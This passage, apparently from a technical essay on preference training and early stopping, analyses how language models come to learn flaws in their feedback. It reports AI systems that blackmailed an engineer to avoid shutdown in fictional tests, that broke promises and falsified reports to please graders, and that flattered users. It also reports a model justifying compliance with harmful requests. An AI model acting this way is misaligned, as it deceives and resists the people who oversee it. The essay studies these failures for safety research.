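The length of the responses suggests why scores dip. Early in training, the model's responses became very long and kept returning to unproductive approaches. Later they became shorter, and the correct ones contained more checking. Stopping at the first dip would have kept a model that had copied the length of the worked solutions without learning the method. During the dip, a developer can't easily tell this incomplete learning from overfitting. It is safer to save the model at intervals, train well past the dip and compare the saved versions.

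Sixteen epochs did little harm when the learning rate (the size of each update) declined as usual, but overfitting eventually appeared when the rate stayed constant. Scores on some unfamiliar tasks then fell late in training, and when the constant rate was doubled, even mathematics scores fell. Recovery also depended on good data and a capable model. Training on human-written solutions of mixed quality cut the coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%, with little or no recovery. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from the good solutions.

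Training on the long solutions improved the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning but made it less safe. In 67% of its responses to harmful requests, the trained model produced a justification for complying, such as that the request was educational, and then complied. The original model did this in 6%. Stopping training when science performance is best may therefore be bad for safety.

These results come from supervised training on checked answers, so they transfer only partly to preference data. Checked answers contain little noise, and the shrinkage formula yields little restraint when v is small. The training also had no learned reward for the model to exploit. In the summarisation tests of χPO, by contrast, DPO at its loosest setting only got worse with more epochs. A dip during preference training therefore doesn't show by itself whether performance will recover or overoptimisation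 has begun.

### Less fitting or different data?

Anthropic faced this choice after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model acting as an agent with access to email could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem mainly to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not include agents using tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where many stories portray AI systems as dangerous. If so, staying close to the reference policy would have preserved the problem.

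They tried several kinds of supervised training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with responses that avoid the misdeed | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
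| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits. The advice data was much less like the tests, yet it improved the test results equally with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did best overall on an older version of the audit. Released models also showed this contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

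Underfitting would probably not have fixed this, even though it resembles overfitting. The narrow training did not improve the audit results, but Kutasov and colleagues do not report that it made them worse. Stopping sooner would have given up some of the improvement on the tests, with no obvious gain elsewhere.

The content of the responses made a large difference. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The researchers also tried selecting responses to the test-like dilemmas with the preference model from Claude's ordinary training. This worked even less well than the selection method that gave 15% misbehaviour, and they suspect that the preference model did not measure good behaviour well in this setting. C_prompt describes this kind of failure,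 and keeping the policy close to its reference would not have fixed the preference model.

Another approach changed the starting point. Before chat training, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In shrinkage terms, training on these documents moves the target closer to the truth, so shrinking towards it does less harm. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents describing different intended behaviour. Fine-tuning alone therefore can't determine how a model will generalise.

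Karouzos and colleagues also got their largest gains from changing the training data. They had a larger model write summaries of news articles and trained Llama to prefer these to the original summaries. DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 78.5%. When the larger model summarised Reddit posts instead, the rate was only 62.9%, so most of the gain came from training on news. With a tenth of the news data, the rate still reached 77.1%.

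This made the summaries less varied. DPO's diversity score, which measures how much the meaning varies between summaries of the same article, fell from 0.24 to 0.07. About one in ten summaries followed the larger model's template, which began with "The article discusses". GRPO, trained with a reward model built from the same news data, won 80.2% of comparisons and kept a diversity score of 0.25. GRPO's KL penalty may have helped, but so may its training on the policy's own responses, and the experiment did not separate the two.

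These studies of new data don't compare the two remedies directly, because none included a matching run that fitted the old data less closely. Still, the gains from suitable data were much larger than those Le and colleagues got from restraint. A developer who can't collect such data has some reason to try a light restraint, but should set its strength by testing on a kind of task left out of training, because the same strength can affect models differently. Keeping 75% of the weight change helped Llama on unfamiliar data and hurt Qwen, even though both trained on the same dataset.

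## Does a model learn the intended values before it learns the flaws in the feedback?

The variance argument doesn't help with systematic errors in the feedback, so the case for stopping training early to avoid them depends on what the model learns first. If it learns what raters meant before it learns their errors, a developer can stop in between and keep mostly what they meant. Stopping early is harmful if the errors come first, because the model keeps them and misses some of what raters meant.

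### Random mistakes come late

When the flaws are random mistakes, it is well established that models learn the correct labels first. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave standard image networks completely random labels, and the networks learned them all. In the same year Devansh Arpit and colleagues trained networks on a mix of right and wrong labels. Accuracy on clean test images rose early, then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels.

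At the start of training, each comparison between a better and a worse answer pushes on the network about equally hard. If annotators got 180 of 1,000 comparisons wrong, 820 push the network towards the general lesson "prefer the better answer" and 180 push it away, which leaves a net push of 640. A label that is wrong by accident has nothing in common with the other wrong labels, so the network can fit it only by learning peculiarities of that one pair, and the push towards learning those is 1.

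Now suppose that the worse answer was flattering in all 180 wrong comparisons, and that flattery appears nowhere else in the data. Those labels all push the model towards preferring flattery, with a combined force of 180. This reduces the intended lesson's lead from 640:1 to less than 4:1.

The developer also can't use held-out comparisons from the same annotators to detect when the model is learning their taste for flattery. Those comparisons contain the same taste, so learning it improves the model's predictions on them. Developers usually know to stop training when these predictions get worse, which happens when a model memorises random noise in its training data.

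### When the flaw is a pattern too

A reward model with two adjustable weights, one for how correct an answer is and one for how flattering, shows what decides the order. If the two qualities vary independently across pairs, and training takes small steps on a squared loss, each weight after training time t is

final weight × (1 − e^(−λt))

where λ measures how strongly that quality varies across the pairs, as the network represents it. Suppose maximum preference fit gives correctness a weight of 1 and flattery a weight of 0.5. The table compares stopping at t = 2 with stopping at t = 30, when one quality has a λ of 1 and the other a λ of 0.1.

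| Quality that varies more | Correctness, flattery at t = 2 | Correctness, flattery at t = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.86, 0.09 | 1.00, 0.48 |
| Flattery | 0.18, 0.43 | 0.95, 0.50 |

Stopping early works very well in the top row. In the bottom row, it produces a model that puts more than twice as much weight on flattery as on correctness, which further training would have corrected. Penalizing weights for moving away from zero gives the same ordering, because it shrinks the weight with the smaller λ most.

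The value of λ depends on the network, so it can't be determined from a preference dataset alone. A quality that the network learned to represent clearly during pretraining will have a large λ, while one it barely represents will have a small λ, even if the answers differ a lot in that quality.

### Is the intended value simpler?

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment by Default* (2020) gives a reason to expect the top row. A model that has learned to predict a lot of data about the world may already have a concept of human values, because so much human behaviour depends on them. The labels then only have to pick out that concept. Since the labels contain errors, a detailed model of how people produced them would fit them better than the concept of human values does. But that model would be more complicated, because it has to include what the raters could see and what tended to fool them. Some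 form of regularisation (Wentworth suggests noise) might therefore lead the model to use its concept of human values instead of modelling the labelling process.

A model might not learn the intended values first, because it can exploit the labelling process without learning all of it. "Longer is better" is a very simple rule, and it accounts for a good part of what goes wrong with human ratings.

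Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn somewhat as brains do, made a sharper objection in a 2025 essay, revised in 2026. He asks why the thing we want should be simpler than nearby things we don't want. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so he doesn't think the good rule is simpler. He expects a learner to acquire the bad rule first, because it is directly connected to people's reactions, since they get annoyed when they notice they have been misled. If he is right, training would teach the wrong rule from the first update, and stopping early would not prevent it.

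Byrnes offers no experiment to support this, and he is writing about a different kind of system. He treats the KL penalty in language model training as a separate subject because it restrains behaviour, while he is concerned with desires. His point about order still applies to preference data, and simple arithmetic shows that the problem is worse.

Suppose raters notice 80% of misleading answers. On those pairs, "don't mislead" and "don't get caught" predict the same label. On the other 20%, raters prefer the misleading answer, which fits "don't get caught" and contradicts "don't mislead". No pair favours the intended rule over the flawed one, so the intended rule can lead only if pretraining gave it a head start. If we allow for one wrong label in ten under each rule, every unnoticed case shifts the odds ninefold towards the flawed rule, and four of them erase a head start of 1,000 to 1.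 Tempering the likelihood with an η of 0.01 would postpone this to about the 315th case, but real datasets hold tens of thousands of comparisons. Networks don't weigh two rules this neatly, but the evidence still favours the flawed rule.

One reply to Byrnes is that a model may mislead people because doing so helps it achieve some other goal, not because it has learned to value avoiding detection. The deception would then result from the model's planning ability, and fitting the preference data less closely would do little to prevent it.

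Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related simplicity argument about models that pursue reward itself. Reward is a simple goal, and pursuing it leads directly to rewarded behaviour. A model that pursued something else, and pleased its trainers only as a means to it, would need an extra step of reasoning each time. By this argument, the flaw may be at least as simple as the intended value.

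Several experiments on language models suggest that models learn surface features first, though the evidence isn't conclusive. Rafailov and colleagues found that the models closest to the reference policy relied more on length than those that had moved further. In Ren and colleagues' mathematics training, the model copied the length of the worked solutions before it learned the method. Both findings seem to fit the case in the bottom row of the table.

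The flaw may have been growing from the beginning in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the gold reward rose before it fell. The early rise seems to suggest that the model learned the intended values first, but it shows only that the gains outweighed the losses up to that point.

### How fast a trait spreads

For a policy, the formula for the optimum at a given β also gives the speed at which a flaw grows. Let 1/β rise from zero, which loosens the restraint step by step. The share of responses that have some trait then grows at the rate

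share × (average reward of responses with the trait − average reward of all responses)

This is the covariance between the trait and the reward. Biologists know the relation from the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

In the earlier example, the prompt has a vague answer A, a good answer B and a flattering, wrong answer C, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the average reward is 0.5. B's probability starts growing at a rate of 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15, and C's at 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.15. The model therefore starts learning the intended answer and the flawed one at the same rate, because C's larger reward advantage offsets its lower initial probability.

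The result changes if the reference policy flatters more or less often. Here B starts at 30% throughout, and A takes up the rest:

| Flattery in the reference policy | β with the highest gold reward | Gold reward there | Flattery there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.12 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 40% | No training at all | 0.30 | 40% |

If flattery is rare before training, the good answer gains probability first, and a well-chosen restraint more than doubles the gold reward. The good answer loses probability from the first step if flattery is already common. Even in the best case, stopping at the ideal point only limits the flaw, since flattery is by then 18 times as common as it was before training.

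A trait can also spread even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this using a policy that is a table of probabilities over a limited set of actions, trained with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The reward depends only on an action's quality, but some actions also have a trait that is correlated with quality. The experimenters varied how common the trait was at the start and how strong the correlation was, without changing the reward function. Positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, and the changes matched the Price equation very closely. So if warm, detailed answers also tend to be flattering, flattery can spread even if no rater wanted it.

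Teun van der Weij and colleagues address the same question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. Van der Weij's team checked the framework against several reinforcement learning set-ups and models.

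The variety of training environments may matter too. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 20 updates, and each one doubles the odds of whatever strategy it rewards. With a single environment, the odds of a narrow habit that works there double 20 times. The odds of a general strategy of working out what earns reward also double 20 times, so if it started out rarer than the habit, it stays rarer. If the same 20 updates are split evenly across ten environments, each with its own narrow habit, the odds of each habit double only twice, a factor of 4, while those of the general strategy still double 20 times, a factor of about a million. The general strategy can therefore start 250,000 times rarer than each habit and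 still overtake it.

A flaw that grows like this is barely noticeable early in training and dominates near the end, which is the pattern early stopping relies on.

### One training run at several stages

The most direct evidence on which a model learns first comes from a single reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined four versions of the reasoning model o3, saved from early to late in that run. They wanted to know how far each version did what it believed was rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

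A model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers act alike whenever the grader and developers want the same thing, so ordinary behaviour can't show which one a model follows. The researchers therefore used thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts to train one copy of the model to believe that the grader wants one thing and another party wants the opposite. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows which party the model follows.

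The researchers began with inconsequential coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They retrained 36 copies of each version of the model, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) and two directions (which party preferred which option). Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference over each other party's more than earlier versions did. Results for pairings without the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

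The same method then set honesty against finishing the job. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
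| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. The difference was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

This fits the picture of a flaw that arrives late, but it supports stopping early less than it seems to, because the early version was already dishonest. Before it read any of the documents, it broke the promise much more than 40% of the time. Both sets of documents lowered that rate, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general. When both versions believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke the promise less often, 9% of the time against 24%. Further training increased the model's dependence on the grader.

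In tests designed to elicit reasoning about graders, even the early version reasoned openly about them in about 30% of transcripts, as did the late version. These four versions can't show what happened before the early one.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three harder tests, it showed the copy trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

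The increase during o3's training was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but results were mixed on the other two. Most of the tasks were short, and all the o3 evidence comes from one run.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This null result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that there is no reward-seeking or that the documents are poor. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the o3 trend holds for models in general.

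These results are also only weak evidence about preference data. The o3 run rewarded success on tasks that a program could score, whereas a reward model trained on human comparisons learns the raters' preferences, good and bad. The rise in reward-seeking shows that one flaw can grow with training, but not when a model starts to favor flattery or length.

A developer also might not notice the right moment to stop training. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching. Training against bad behaviour may then correct only the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

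### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback rewarded the wrong thing in a deployed product when an update made GPT-4o endorse almost anything its users said. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, began withdrawing it within days, and explained the failure in two posts. The company trains each update on several reward signals, and for this one it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI noted that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. It concluded that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

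Less fitting might have reduced the fault without removing it. Suppose the reference policy gives an honest and a flattering answer equally often. The older signals score the honest answer 1 point higher, and the new signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher, so the flattering answer scores 1 point higher overall. With a β of 1, the trained policy gives the flattering answer 73% of the time. Raising β to 4, which means less fitting, lowers this to 56%, but no value of β lowers it below 50%. With β still at 1, leaving out the new signal lowers it to 27%.

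The larger β also makes the policy less responsive, in the same proportion, to everything else that people asked for.

Restraint does better if the reference policy is the previous release, which already gave the honest answer 73% of the time. The faulty update would lower that to 50% with a β of 1 and to 68% with a β of 4. But no value of β makes the policy better than it was before the update, so the best choice is to ignore the new data completely, which is in effect what OpenAI did when it withdrew the update.

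Early stopping could have helped more only if sycophancy appeared late in training. OpenAI's posts don't describe intermediate versions of the model, so nobody outside the company can check whether it did. There is some reason to think it appeared early. Agreeing with the user looks much the same on every topic, so thousands of ratings push the model in the same direction. Being right takes different knowledge for each question, and people often rate an answer before they find out whether it was right. Byrnes's point about immediate reactions applies here, because those reactions are the training signal.

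OpenAI's offline tests and its trials with a small share of users also gave no warning. The results looked good, so a developer watching them for a turning point would have seen no reason to stop training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it said afterwards that it would add one.

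## What goes wrong if values are only partly learned?

Stopping short of maximum preference fit can keep some of the raters' errors out of a model, but it may also keep out some of what they rightly wanted. As an argument, this objection has four premises:

1. A language model learns what people value during preference training.
2. A model that stops short has learned only part of it, and nobody chose which part.
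3. A model that pursues part of what people value and ignores the rest can do serious harm.
4. Partly learned values are unstable. They extend in odd ways to new situations, and later training wears them away.

### Weak values and missing values

A model with partly learned values may hold every value weakly, or it may hold some at full strength and lack others. The choice of method largely decides which. Suppose the labels teach three values that the network learns at very different speeds, λ, in the simple model used earlier for correctness and flattery. The table shows how much of its fully fitted weight each value ends up with:

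| Method | Fast (λ = 1) | Medium (λ = 0.1) | Slow (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double β, or average the weights halfway back | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stop training at t = 10 | 100% | 63% | 10% |
| Penalise weights for moving from their starting values | 91% | 50% | 9% |

The first row describes weak values. The trade-offs between the learned values stay the same, but the reference policy's tendencies have more influence. Suppose the reference policy gives a misleading answer four times as often as an honest one, and the honest answer scores 2 points higher. With a β of 1, the trained policy is honest 65% of the time. With a β of 2, it is honest 40% of the time, so most of its answers are still misleading.

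Stopping training early or penalising large weights leaves the model with almost none of the value that it learns slowly. Removing the hardest preference pairs from the data has a similar effect on any value that appears only in those pairs.

A large β can also keep the trained policy from acting on a value if the reference policy hardly ever does what that value calls for, because β limits how far training can raise the probability of a rare response.

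When a model learns only part of the intended values, nobody has chosen which part. Steven Byrnes calls this path dependence in his essay on stopping early, which also questions whether the intended values are learned first. If an agent keeps learning until it fully pursues its reward, people can at least reason about the result by studying the reward. If learning stops sooner, the agent's values depend on the order of its training and perhaps even on the random seed. Byrnes considers this the lesser of two dangers of stopping early.

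In language models, path dependence is mainly a problem for early stopping. For given scores and a given β, there is only one best policy, so all training runs that reach it have the same values, but runs that stop early can end up with different ones.

Maximum preference fit doesn't solve the problem either, because many policies fit the same comparisons equally well and accidents of training decide between them.

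### An objective that leaves something out

A policy that has not learned a value may still behave acceptably, because it acts like the reference policy in that respect. Problems arise when it pursues its other values at the expense of the missing one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

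Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and want to maximize the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the system's objective includes only those two.

Suppose the two measured attributes start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, and that no attribute can fall below zero. If the machine raises the measured attributes together, the result is:

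| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Machine's objective | What the designers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine does useful work at first. But as it gains the last 0.6 points of its objective, the designers lose 3.4 points, more than it had ever gained for them.

The theorem generalises the last row to any objective that omits at least one attribute and always favours more of the attributes it includes. Optimising such an objective without limit eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, as happens when more of a good thing brings less and less benefit. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In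 the example, the omitted attribute can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

Some values will probably always be left out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to legal contracts, which routinely have gaps because nobody can foresee every situation or afford to write a clause for each.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more extreme claim in 2009, that human value is fragile. He imagined a mind with almost all human values but not the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. That future would lack most of what people care about, even though nearly all of the mind's values were right.

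Both arguments concern optimisation without limit, so neither is a simple case against underfitting. An incomplete objective is a reason to optimise it less. In the recommender example, the outcome is best when optimisation stops at about 60% of the possible gain in the machine's objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedies also limit what the machine changes. If the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and values the others correctly, any gain in its objective is a real gain. A KL penalty is a crude version of this because it discourages change in general, whether or not the change matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it is hard to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

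The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that would add the most utility per unit of resources. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are worth more than three times as much per unit as the other two attributes, so the original objective is the right one. Once all four reach 5, that advantage is gone and the designers should stop the machine. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revisions. If the machine could squander an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

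This defence of underfitting fails when a developer stops a model from learning more values without limiting how hard it pursues the ones it has. In a chatbot that answers in a single turn, a large β limits both learning and pursuit, because the policy's probabilities directly determine its behaviour. But an agent that plans may search hard for ways to achieve its goals even if it learned them from very light training. Byrnes worries about agents of this kind, which he expects to carry out strategies that nobody has tried before.

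### Matching the search to the reliability of the values

Jeremy Gillen has proposed limiting the search as well. His agent optimises less when its knowledge of what people want is less reliable. The proposal builds on the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem, an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

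A quantilizer needs a base distribution of plans that people more or less trust, such as those a human employee might come up with. It ranks the plans by a proxy for their value, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With a q of 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans. The proxy scores 999 of them correctly, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining plan is a disaster worth −10, but the proxy ranks it first.

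| Agent | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the base distribution | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| Picks from the top 10% | 1% | 0.84 |
| Picks from the top 1% | 10% | −0.10 |
| Picks the top plan | 100% | −10 |

A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the proxy gets wrong. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Best-of-n sampling does, with n in place of 1/q, because a response can be chosen only if it is among the n samples drawn from the reference policy.

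Gillen uses the guarantee to choose q. A developer can estimate the proxy's average error on ordinary plans by testing it on examples kept out of training. If that average is at most 0.01, the average error when q is 10% is at most 0.1. Halving the proxy's error allows q to be half as large for the same risk. In Gillen's full version, which starts from a range of possible utility functions, the best policy sometimes avoids the highest-ranked plans because their estimates are too noisy.

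This is a good answer to the claim that small errors in values must be catastrophic, but it depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a heap of apples with one rotten apple, where an apple picked at random is very likely safe. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If a tenth of the apples are rotten and the proxy ranks rotten apples highest, picking from the top 10% always gives a rotten one.

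A language model's reference policy can easily be like that second heap. In the earlier example with vague, good and flattering responses, the flattering response has a 10% chance under the reference policy and the highest proxy reward. A quantilizer with a q of 10% therefore always flatters. With a q of 40%, it gives the good response 75% of the time and has a gold reward of 0.75, about twice what the best β achieves. The right q depends on how common the fault is, which can't be determined from the proxy.

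An agent that picks separately from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps could make one particular plan ten billion times as likely. Gillen's agent therefore has to apply its limit to whole plans wherever the risk of one step depends on the others. Gillen also acknowledges that a quantilizer might build a maximiser as its successor.

Limiting how strongly an agent optimises also makes it less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that this is unlikely to be an efficient safeguard, because it reduces all of an agent's planning and not only the harmful part. Gillen agrees that his method would severely restrict capabilities until people get much better at teaching values, and that developers would be tempted to bypass it.

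### Whether values have to be exact

In another reply, the alignment researcher Alex Turner questions the assumption that an agent will exploit every flaw in its values. Turner's example is a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or about whether she judges him to be working hard. If he cares about working hard, he has no reason to look for schemes that fool anyone. But if he cares about her judgement, he will look for whatever she rates most highly, so she has to be right about every scheme he could think of.

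On Turner's account, human values work like the first case. A value is a set of influences on decisions, each of which applies in certain situations. Someone who loves sweets may grab one when they see it, plan a trip to buy some when hungry, and salivate when someone mentions them. If they stopped salivating, they would still love sweets. Nothing in their mind searches for the situation that would activate these influences most strongly.

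An agent that can think about its own thinking should avoid searching for plans that would deceive its own judgement. If it wants to make diamonds, for example, it can predict that such a search won't produce many diamonds.

If Turner is right, a policy with weak or imprecise values could be quite safe. But his reply doesn't cover values that are missing entirely. The sweets example removes only a small part of a value, while Yudkowsky's example removes a whole one. Turner accepts that a very powerful agent would be deadly if it cared about something irrelevant and not about people.

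The reply also doesn't apply to reward models. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both search for responses that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's judgement, like the mother's, must hold up everywhere. Turner's argument can apply only to the policy that training produces.

An influence that applies only in certain situations may be easy to avoid. A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives the example of someone whose quickest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. Wearing a mask solves the problem, and disliking the smell gives the person no reason not to wear one. Similarly, an agent that feels reluctant to mislead only when it recognises that it is misleading might settle on a plan in which it misleads without recognising it. Turner says he doesn't yet have a satisfactory design for the kind of reflective agent he describes.

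### Extending a value to new cases

Byrnes considers concept extrapolation the greater danger of stopping early. Words such as "helpful" and "flourishing" stand for loose sets of associations that usually occur together but may not in an unfamiliar situation. In Byrnes's example, persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith fits some associations of such a concept well and others badly.

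Byrnes argues that people overestimate how well concepts like "flourishing" extend to new situations, because a person in doubt can keep thinking about the case and notice how they feel about it. "Flourishing" is partly another word for "good", so someone asking whether a strange new situation counts as flourishing consults all of their moral feelings, and the concept seems to give a sensible answer. An AI without those feelings has only its learned associations. It might form a preference almost at random, or stop caring about the concept.

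Researchers disagree about how bad the result would be. Some expect disaster, while others expect an AI that makes philosophical mistakes and gradually goes wrong. Byrnes leans towards disaster but calls this "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

Several commenters replied that language models already extend moral judgements well. One guessed that, in a new situation, Claude Opus 4 would come closer than most people to the verdict Byrnes would reach after a day's reflection. Another would rather see the world governed by something with that model's morals than by a randomly chosen person.

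Byrnes mostly agrees about current models. He thinks they behave acceptably mainly because they learned to imitate human writing. He worries about future AI. He expects a different kind that doesn't learn by imitation, and even without one, he expects reinforcement learning to become more influential. He also thinks competition will favour systems that are more determined and more willing to bend rules.

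His answer supports the case for underfitting in language models. If good judgement in new situations comes mainly from imitation, staying close to the reference policy helps preserve that judgement, which heavy reinforcement learning puts at risk. His answer also weakens the premise that a model learns what people value during preference training. But human writing also contains bad examples to imitate, such as the stories about dangerous AI systems that Anthropic blamed for some of Claude's misbehaviour.

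The extrapolation problem applies less to chat models. Byrnes is writing about an agent that keeps learning about the world after its desires stop changing, so the concepts those desires depend on shift. A chat model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. New situations still arise, but a policy at maximum preference fit has no labels for them either. Collecting judgements about new situations as they appear would help in both cases, and resembles the regular revisions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

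Byrnes thinks that stopping all learning at a single point is too crude, and prefers to block some updates and allow others. He suggests that human compassion works partly this way, because people learn it from encounters with others who are physically present and don't unlearn it when those others are absent and betraying them would have no consequences. In July 2026 he added that he no longer sees this mechanism as central to where kindness comes from.

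A developer could apply the same idea to preference data by leaving out topics on which raters can't tell whether an answer is misleading. The remaining labels would then fit "don't mislead" and "don't get caught" equally well.

### What further preference training removes

Fitting preferences more closely can also make a model lose some of what it had already learned from people. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested DPO on a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with two datasets of human answers. In all four combinations, DPO improved the fit to the preferences but lowered the probability of the answers people had written.

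When the researchers first trained a model on the human answers, DPO moved its responses away from human ones in all four cases. DPO moved responses closer to human ones in three of the four cases when they started from the unchanged model. Writing like a person isn't the same as sharing people's values, and readers may well prefer answers that few people would write. Still, the result shows that a policy whose training stops early can retain a similarity to human writing that a fully trained one loses.

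### Drift back towards pretraining

Developers often train a model again after its preference training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained further in this way tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on example answers and saved three versions of each along the way. They then trained each version on the responses of the others. Training a later version on an earlier version's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, though in a few cases the difference was below 1%. The test is also indirect, because the loss depends on how predictable the responses are, and the earlier versions may have written more predictable text.

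A second experiment is more relevant to underfitting. Ji and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on more positive examples were more positive at first, but their positivity fell faster, and they ended up less positive than the models trained on fewer. The decline slowed after the initial drop. A test with safe and unsafe conversations showed the same pattern.

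The effect grew with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with the amount of pretraining across versions of the small model TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

Ji and colleagues' explanation is that the pretraining text vastly outweighs the tuning data. In their theorem, a small amount of new text disturbs the model's fit to each body of data in inverse proportion to that body's size. If pretraining used a million times as much text as tuning, the fit to the tuning data would worsen about a million times as fast. The theorem assumes that the model learns all the data together as one pool. In practice the tuning data comes last, so the millionfold difference isn't a realistic prediction. The researchers also note that they had to assume a particular distribution for the data, and that they could not afford to test the effect across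 the whole course of pretraining and tuning.

These results support the premise that later training can erode what a model has learned. But the models with the most tuning declined the most, so the results don't support closer fitting as the remedy. The experiments used supervised training on examples, though, and preference training may behave differently.

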